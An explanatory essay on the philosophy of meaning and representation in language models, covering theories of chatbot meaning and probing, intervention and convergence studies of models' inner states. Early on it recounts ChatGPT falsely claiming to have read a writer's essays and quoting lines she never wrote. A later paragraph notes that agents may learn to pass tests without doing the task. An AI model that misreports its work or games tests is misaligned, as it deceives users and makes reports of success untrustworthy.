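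Stone and Stojnić think that an adequate theory of human language already covers chatbots. They hold that sentences get their meanings from the conventions of a language together with the mechanisms that produce the sentences. They accept that people usually have communicative intentions, but point out that what people say can differ from what they have in mind. Someone who says "turn left" while meaning to say "turn right" has still given a wrong direction. Here the convention determines the meaning despite the speaker's intention, whereas in Sita's case her intention determined which of two conventions applied. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that conventions limit what a speaker can mean, so the dispute is about what meaning, if any, remains when there is no intention.

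Stone and Stojnić also argue that we need to treat chatbot sentences as meaningful to criticise them. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It wrote that it had read every word, and it quoted lines she had never written. To call those sentences false, or the quotations invented, we have to take the words in their ordinary sense. Stone and Stojnić add that calling a chatbot's output meaningful is not praise for the chatbot.

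This shows how people treat the sentences but doesn't show that they are right to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a chatbot's output seems meaningful and that people can use it to gain true beliefs and even knowledge. They could say that Guinzburg gave the words a meaning when she read them, and that what she read into them was false.

### Can a model borrow other people's meanings?

If ants happened to leave a track in the shape of the word "Shakespeare", the track wouldn't refer to the poet. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a language model's words are different because they come from text in which people had long used them to refer to things. People today can refer to Shakespeare without having met him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him. On this view, whether a model can also refer to him depends on whether it belongs to that community.

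Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss a case of this kind of borrowing. Suppose Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat the speaker meant. They agree that her report takes its meaning from that speaker's intention. But they think such cases are rare, and there is usually no single speaker behind a model's use of "bat". The model's training text included many sentences about both the animal and the equipment, so the community's use of the word doesn't settle which one the model's sentence is about.

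Something inside the model might settle which meaning "bat" has. Just as "play" gets different vectors in different contexts, "bat" will probably get one vector after a description of a cave and another after a description of a cricket match. If that difference affects whether the model then writes about wings or batsmen, it does part of what Sita's intention did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would deny that a vector is an intention, but their examples require only that something select a meaning. They need a further reason to think that only an intention could.

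Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe the limits of meaning borrowed from human texts. If a page of a Shakespeare biography blows into a broken photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare even though nobody meant to make them. Words that a program copies at random from human texts also refer. But if the program happened to arrange them as "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald say the result would be an accident, not a meaningful sentence.

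They then imagine a program that takes a human sentence and replaces each name in it with another. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false, but they take it to be meaningful even if nobody has ever thought it. The program reliably keeps the structure of the original, so the borrowed words still form a meaningful sentence. Language models also preserve structure from the texts they learned from, in much more complicated ways. So a model could produce new and meaningful sentences while being more like a library than a librarian, with no beliefs or intentions of its own.

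New names are harder to explain in this way. Suppose that a chatbot writes a program for sorting recipes, calls it "Marlfinch" and keeps using the name correctly. Nobody had used that name for that program before, so the name's reference can't come from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald point out that we could easily explain this if the model had beliefs and intended to name the program. They conclude that if anything whose behaviour we can explain well in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions has them, such cases are evidence that language models do. That condition is close to Dennett's view and is open to the same objections.

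A defender of the library view might point to astronomy software that searches images of the sky and gives each new star a name based on its position. The name refers to the star before any person has seen it. The software needs no intentions, because astronomers decided on the rule beforehand. Nobody gave the chatbot a rule that pairs "Marlfinch" with one program, but people have a general practice of letting whoever makes a thing name it. The dispute is then whether something without intentions can take part in that practice. Lederman and Mahowald argue that defending the library view against such examples makes it so complicated that there is less reason to hold it.

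Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever attribute a full set of mental states to chatbots. On their view, a chatbot that outputs "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can mean it. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), Cappelen and Dever stress that the impression of talking with someone fades quickly with ELIZA but lasts with current models. Freire and colleagues reply that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that even perfect consistency wouldn't show that the impression was correct, because better performance might only strengthen the illusion.

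The reply about long conversations is weak, since people also lose track of what they were talking about. The point about illusion is better. Stone and Stojnić can explain why the sentence about Madrid is true without supposing that the chatbot believes it, so its truth is little evidence that the chatbot does. Cappelen and Dever need evidence about how the system works or what else it can do.

### Systems that act and find out whether they succeeded

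The dictionary and octopus examples both concern a system that receives only language. Many current systems also receive images, run code and operate other software. Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 post mentions robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, that learn from combinations of images, language, records of movements and information about the position of the robot's body. Unlike the language model in SayCan, these models have inner states that training favoured because those states help to choose successful actions. If a state helps a robot to pick up cups by carrying information about where the cups are, it meets both of Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions without relying on anyone's description of a cup.

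Software agents can make a similar connection without a body. Developers train them partly on whether they complete their tasks, for example by running the programs the agents write and rewarding those that pass tests. When a program fails, the agent may receive an error message. The message is text, but it isn't testimony, because it comes from running the program and not from someone's description of it. An octopus in this position could build the catapult and find out whether it worked.

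This kind of training also reduces the worry that a model's states track only what human judges like, because a program passes or fails its tests whatever anyone thinks of it. But if a program can pass the tests without doing what it is supposed to do, training may favour states that track how to pass.

Harnad said in 2023 that a language model that was also an independent robot "would have a shot at" grounding its words, but that he would believe it understood what it said only if it performed at or near a human level over a lifetime. Current robots fall well short of that. But this is a demanding test of understanding, and it isn't clear why a robot should have to pass it for the state that guides its hand to a cup to be about the cup.

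Other objections apply even to systems that receive more than text. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models have only derived intentionality, including those that take in images and sound. He cites studies in which such models rely too much on text, make too little use of the other inputs, and describe things that aren't there. These studies are evidence that the models use images badly, but not that they never use them. A system that describes a dog where there is none may be misrepresenting the scene rather than failing to represent it.

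Keshet also compares models with a thermometer, which he says has malfunctioned when its reading is wrong but isn't mistaken, because the reading means nothing *to* the thermometer. Adding a camera, a hand or a reward for success doesn't answer that argument. It also doesn't answer Searle, who would call the camera's signals more symbols, or Strawson and Pitt, who think that original intentionality comes from conscious experience. These philosophers disagree with Coelho Mollo and Millière about what aboutness requires, and better machines alone can't settle that disagreement.

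Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have intentions partly because the models learn only from text and so have no information about the things words refer to. That reason doesn't apply to a system trained on images and on the results of its actions. They also argue that models lack the necessary attitudes because of how they process information, and that reason could still apply. Such training doesn't affect their premise that meaning requires a speaker's intentions, which concerns language in general.

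Such systems also make it less clear what does the referring. An agent may consist of several models, a store of notes, a search tool and a program that passes messages between them. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content then belongs to one of the models, to a part that makes plans, or to the whole system over time. They also suggest that a model's states may track features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but don't match any human concept. If so, a chatbot's sentence about a bat could have its ordinary English meaning even though none of the states that produced it represents bats as we think of them.

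## Do the inner states of language models work as representations of the world?

We can't tell from a chatbot's sentence about a bat which of its inner states, if any, represents bats. To find out, researchers compare a model's inner activity with the things its words name. They usually find a structural correspondence, in which relations among the inner states match relations among the things, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. This appeals to people who think that a model trained only on text can represent the world, because a structure can match the world without any contact with it. Anders Søgaard, for example, has used the idea to answer the octopus story.

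### Four cities and four inner states

Suppose that some outer things stand in a relation R and some inner states stand in a relation S. A structural correspondence is a one-to-one mapping f from the states to the things such that, for any two states a and b:

S(a, b) if and only if R(f(a), f(b))

The two relations can be of different kinds. For example, R might be nearness between towns, while S is the strength of a connection between cells.

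Vienna, Bratislava, Budapest and Belgrade lie on the Danube, in that order going downstream. Let R be "is upstream of". Now take any four inner states and pair them with the cities at random:

| Inner state | City | Position going downstream |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Budapest | 3 |
| s2 | Vienna | 1 |
| s3 | Belgrade | 4 |
| s4 | Bratislava | 2 |

We can define S by listing the pairs for which it holds: (s2, s4), (s2, s1), (s2, s3), (s4, s1), (s4, s3) and (s1, s3). S then matches the order of the cities, and we only needed to know that there are four states. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that if this were so, we could know only how many things the world contains.

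S is contrived, but the problem remains if we allow only natural relations. Suppose the four states have activity levels of 5, 2, 8 and 3. "Is more active than" is a natural relation, and we can use it to pair the most active state with Vienna, the next with Bratislava, and so on. We can also use it to pair the same states with any four sisters, from oldest to youngest.

Richer structures are less likely to match by chance. The six distances between four cities can be ranked from shortest to longest in 720 ways, but four states can be paired with four cities in only 24 ways. If every ranking of the distances between inner states were equally likely, at most one set of states in thirty would match the cities under some pairing. Experimenters also can't usually choose the pairing, because the state that the word "Vienna" produces has to go with Vienna, so the chance falls to one in 720. A correspondence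 found in a network may therefore be far from trivial, but it could still have no effect on what the network does.

### Place cells

A correspondence of this kind seems to be useful to rats. The hippocampus contains place cells, each most active when the rat is in a particular familiar place. Cells for neighbouring places excite each other strongly and tend to be active together, so the links between the cells correspond to the layout of the places. According to several models of route planning, activity can spread through these links while the rat isn't moving and pick out the shortest route to a goal. If those models are right, the rat reaches its food because the links match the layout, and it would choose a bad route if they linked two places with a wall between them.

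Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, draws on Shea and others to say that a structural correspondence helps to give a system's inner state its content only if the system exploits that correspondence. That is, later processing must respond to the relation among the inner states, and the system's success must depend on how well that relation matches the outer structure.

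Two examples show why both requirements matter. Slight differences in colour between neurons might happen to correspond to something outside the brain, but nothing in the brain responds to them. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might, by luck, match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the brain uses the distances between its patterns, the asteroids don't help to explain why the frog catches flies.

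The condition partly meets Ramsey's demand that a representation play a role that a map plays and a firing pin doesn't. But it makes the theory depend on functions, because we need to know what counts as success before we can say which correspondence explains it.

### Reading a network's states

To look for a correspondence, researchers often use a probe, a small separate model that they train to read a property from a network's inner activity. If the vector h is the network's state after it processes the name of a city, the simplest probe for latitude is:

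predicted latitude = w · h + b

Training sets the values of w and b. Researchers usually report the probe's accuracy as R², which is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they are no better than guessing the average latitude every time. If h contains more numbers than there are cities, a probe can fit even random vectors perfectly, which is a practical form of Newman's problem. Researchers therefore have to test the probe on cities they didn't use to train it.

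In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues gave prompts containing colour words to three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They compared how similar the resulting states were to one another with how close the colours were in a standard three-dimensional colour space. The match was modest but statistically significant. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark probed the inner states of Llama 2 and Pythia and could read off the locations of landmarks and the dates of events. Along certain directions in the space of states, the events were ordered by date.

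Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Nobody gave the network the rules or showed it a board, but probes of its internal states could recover which discs were on which squares. The researchers then altered those states so that the probes would indicate a different position, and the network's predicted moves largely changed to ones that were legal in that position.

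That last step makes the Othello experiment stronger than the other two. A forester can read a tree's age from its rings although the tree makes no use of them, and a probe might likewise read something that the network never uses. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, add that probes may be able to read several properties from the same states, in which case they can't show which of these the network relies on.

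### Changing a network's states

In an intervention, researchers change an inner state and observe what happens to the output. They often add a vector to the state:

h′ = h + αd

Here d is a direction that seems to encode the property, and α sets the size of the change. A large enough change in any direction may disrupt a network, so researchers need a comparison. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of a direction that separates one human language from another, uses changes of the same size in random directions. In a space with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to d. If only the change along d has the expected effect, the size of the change can't explain that effect.

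*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports directions in a model's states that seemed to encode where objects were. When the researchers added one of these directions just before the model named an object's location, the model gave the matching location 74.3 per cent of the time. The added direction therefore affected the answer, but because it was added so late, it may only have made a word such as "right" more likely, without changing any representation of the object's position.

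The experiment in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) is less open to this objection. It used models that answer questions about photographs. The researchers changed the models' inner states for the words naming the objects, for instance moving "bottle" to the left and "plant" to the right. In the median case, 64.6 per cent of the models' left–right answers swapped. Some answers would have swapped by chance under any such change, but the spatial changes swapped clearly more than that.

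A property can affect a model's answers even when a probe decodes it poorly. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes for spatial properties reached an R² of only about 0.4 at best. Yet when the researchers replaced activity in a model's middle layers with activity from a different spatial problem, its answers shifted towards that problem's solution. The spatial states were fragile, and the model mostly used different ones for questions about relations, orientation and coordinates. They are therefore a poor match for place cells, which form part of a map that an animal uses for many purposes. They could still be representations, just as a sketch map drawn for one journey represents the route even if someone throws it away afterwards.

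Interventions also have limits, because they show that a state matters in the circumstances tested, and the same intervention may have a different effect elsewhere. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that shifting a model's states along one direction had opposite effects on its answers about chakras, depending on whether the prompt was empty or contained a long conversation. The direction may encode different things in different contexts, or the researchers may not have isolated the right state.

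For a structural correspondence, the network also has to respond to *relations* between states. The best evidence of this that Williams discusses comes from Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a particular vector to its state. The model's output was "Warsaw" with this vector and "Poland" without it. The researchers then added the same vector when the model was processing other prompts. A state that would have led to "China" now led to "Beijing", and one that would have led to "Somalia" led to "Mogadishu". Often the addition only moved the right capital up the model's ranking of answers, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. Still, the result suggests that the step from a country's state to its capital's state affects what the model does, unlike the colours of neurons.

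### Does the network mirror the world or the text?

If a network's states for colour words mirror the colours, the reason may be that people use the words in patterns that mirror the colours. A network that learned only those patterns would also mirror the colours, much as a copy of a map matches the country.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show how much this rival explanation can account for. They studied simple word embedding models, which learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. The vectors these models learn for the months form a circle, and those for the years form a curved line, as they do in large language models. A linear probe can also read the coordinates of places from these vectors.

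To explain this, they start from a regularity in the text. Let Pᵢ be how often word i appears, and Pᵢⱼ how often words i and j appear together. For months, years and places, it is approximately true that:

Pᵢⱼ = Pᵢ × Pⱼ × C(distance between i and j)

C is a function that depends only on how far apart the two months, years or places are. January appears with February about as often, relative to how common the words are, as June does with July. Karkada and colleagues prove that a model trained on such counts gives each month a vector made of waves that run round the year. If we place the months 30 degrees apart, the two largest components for the month at angle θ are:

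(a cos θ, a sin θ)

These are the coordinates of a point on a circle of radius a, so December is next to January even though they are at opposite ends of the list. Faster waves add ripples to the shape.

When Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appeared together, the circle still appeared in models with vectors of moderate length. Their explanation is that the time of year affects the use of many other words. "Snow", for example, presumably appears near January and February more often than near July, at least in texts from the northern hemisphere.

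This considerably weakens the evidence from probes. If counting pairs of words is enough to produce readable coordinates, then finding coordinates in a large language model doesn't show that it has anything like a rat's map. It also doesn't show that the model represents only words, because the counts get this structure from the seasons and the positions of cities. We still have to ask which correspondence the network exploits.

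Williams accepts that this question is open for models trained only on text, and proposes a way to answer it. Like Shea, he holds that what counts as success depends on which results shaped the system, so an answer may succeed by pre-training's standard but fail by post-training's. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would succeed at predicting what people write but fail at naming capitals.

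A model that only predicts text might still exploit a correspondence between its inner states and the world. To continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from the real capitals and then make its answer less accurate, or it might rely only on patterns among the words. Williams suggests looking at cases where these two methods would lead to different answers. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer's states to fit either the real pairs of countries and capitals or the most common pairs of words. If fitting the real pairs improves the model's performance more, that is evidence that the model exploits the correspondence with the world. Better performance would mean giving higher probability to what people actually write for a purely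 pre-trained model, and giving more true answers for a model trained to be accurate.

Yida Chen and colleagues came fairly close to this test in 2023. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from two models' inner states, then moved the state for a city towards or away from the coordinates that the probe associated with it. Moving the state away made the models much worse at identifying the city's country, and moving it closer helped slightly. Williams thinks the researchers should have measured success by the probability of the answers rather than their truth, because both models were only pre-trained. He also objects that they didn't test whether changing how well the states matched word statistics would have a larger effect.

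His proposal is the right kind of experiment, but it can only rule out a simple version of the rival explanation. "Sydney" may be the city name that appears most often with "Australia", but after the words "the capital of Australia is", people usually write "Canberra". A network that captured all the patterns in what people write would capture this one too. Its answers would match those of a network that tracked the facts, except where people usually get the facts wrong, so the test would have far fewer cases that could distinguish the two.

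### Accurate predictions without a coherent map

There is also evidence that a network can do its task very well without a coherent model of its subject. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of directions on a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each list gave a start and a destination, then a series of moves such as north or east. One model learned from the shortest routes. Its next move was legal almost every time, 97 per cent of its routes between new pairs of places were the shortest possible, and a probe could identify the current intersection from its internal states 91 per cent of the time.

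Those results suggest that the model had learned a map, but legal moves are weak evidence of one. The researchers describe a game in which players drop discs into a grid with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high. A program that ignores the grid and chooses a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

They therefore tested whether the model treated two journeys alike when both had reached the same intersection and had the same destination, since the same moves are then possible in both. The model scored only 0.10, where 1 is perfect. Random detours at 1 per cent of its moves reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent, and detours at 10 per cent reduced it to 8 per cent. So the probe could read the intersection from the network even though the network mostly failed to produce valid routes when detours were frequent.

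A second model learned from random routes instead of shortest routes. It was much better at telling different positions apart, and it still produced valid routes 97 per cent of the time when half of its moves were detours. But its map was also poor. When the researchers tried to draw the streets that its routes implied, they had to include streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because adding errors to correct routes at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

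The same study tested eight language models on puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the answer. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers for the two sets about which further clues were allowed. GPT-4 scored 0.21 on this consistency test, and the best model scored 0.53. Newer models may well do better, but these results show that solving such puzzles doesn't require a coherent model of the possibilities.

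In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton explained such orbits with a single law, on which the force between a sun of mass m₁ and a planet of mass m₂ at a distance r is:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

To test whether the network had learned anything like this, they trained it further on a limited number of examples of forces and looked at how it generalised. It predicted forces poorly. When they searched for formulas that fitted the predictions, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of one of the masses and not on distance.

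They found something similar in Othello. When they trained networks further to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seem to have kept the information needed to predict moves and lost some of the rest. By Williams's standard, the networks could still have states that represent part of the board, but it would be misleading to say those states represent the position as a player sees it.

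Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, think the orbit network failed because of its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own random vector at the start of training. The network therefore had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it never learned this very well. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training, and varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

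| Positions available to the network | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given two positions, the network encoded the force almost perfectly in its states. Given 100, it encoded the shape of the planet's elliptical path, which Johannes Kepler had described before Newton, and its long-range predictions were more accurate. Liu and colleagues regard only the network that encoded the force as having learned the mechanism, which is a fair point about physics. But the ellipse is also a real feature of the orbit, so a network that tracks it represents the planet's motion even though it has not found Newton's law.

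This doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues, who tested whether a network would use the force to solve a new problem. Liu and colleagues haven't shown that theirs would. Their evidence comes from probes, and a network that receives only two positions can hardly predict the next one without computing something close to the force.

### Do different models converge on one picture of reality?

Comparing networks trained on different kinds of data is another way to test whether their inner states reflect the world or only the text. If a network trained on images and one trained on text arrive at the same structure, word statistics alone can't explain it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, and compares this model to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

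One of their tests uses 1,024 images with captions. For each image i, they find the ten other images with the most similar states in the vision network, and the ten other captions with the most similar states in the language network. If A and B are these two sets, the score for i is:

|A ∩ B| / 10

This is the proportion of neighbours that the two networks agree on. The average score rose as the language models became more capable.

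Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that in a set of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a car may be whatever other vehicles the set happens to include. With millions of images, the nearest neighbours in the vision network may be cars in the same pose, while those in the language network may be captions about the same make of car. For one pair of networks, the average score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million, which is still far above chance. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the networks share broad categories but arrange things differently within them.

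Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examine measures that compare the whole arrangement of states instead of nearest neighbours. These measures tend to give larger networks higher scores even when the networks being compared are unrelated. Longer vectors raise the score if the number of samples stays the same. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

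To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which captions went with which images, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. They did this for 204 pairs of vision and language models. With one measure of overall similarity, the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them, and they name this weaker claim after Aristotle.

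Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the correction may have removed a real trend. In one family of language models, correcting the best match across layers changed a correlation of 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, similarity still rose with model size. It therefore remains unclear whether networks converge on an overall structure. Networks that learn to predict the same environment may be a more favourable case. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that their states converge, though differences in architecture limit how far.

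The broad agreement between vision and language networks is evidence against the idea that the structure exists only in text, at least when the vision network learned from images without captions. The shared categories most likely come from the things that people both photograph and write about.

But Landau and Keren object that agreement between networks, however strong, doesn't determine what their states represent. The disjunction problem arises again here because the measures compare patterns of similarity, and two networks could share a pattern whether their states represented dogs, or dogs and foxes, or only features of the images and captions. They think researchers need to identify the particular states that carry content, find out what later parts of the network do with them, and explain how those states contribute to success and failure at a task.

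They also take the re-analysis by Gröger and colleagues to show that the disjunction problem has practical consequences. This seems to confuse two problems. Gröger and colleagues removed similarity that chance could have produced, but the disjunction problem remains even when none of the similarity is due to chance.
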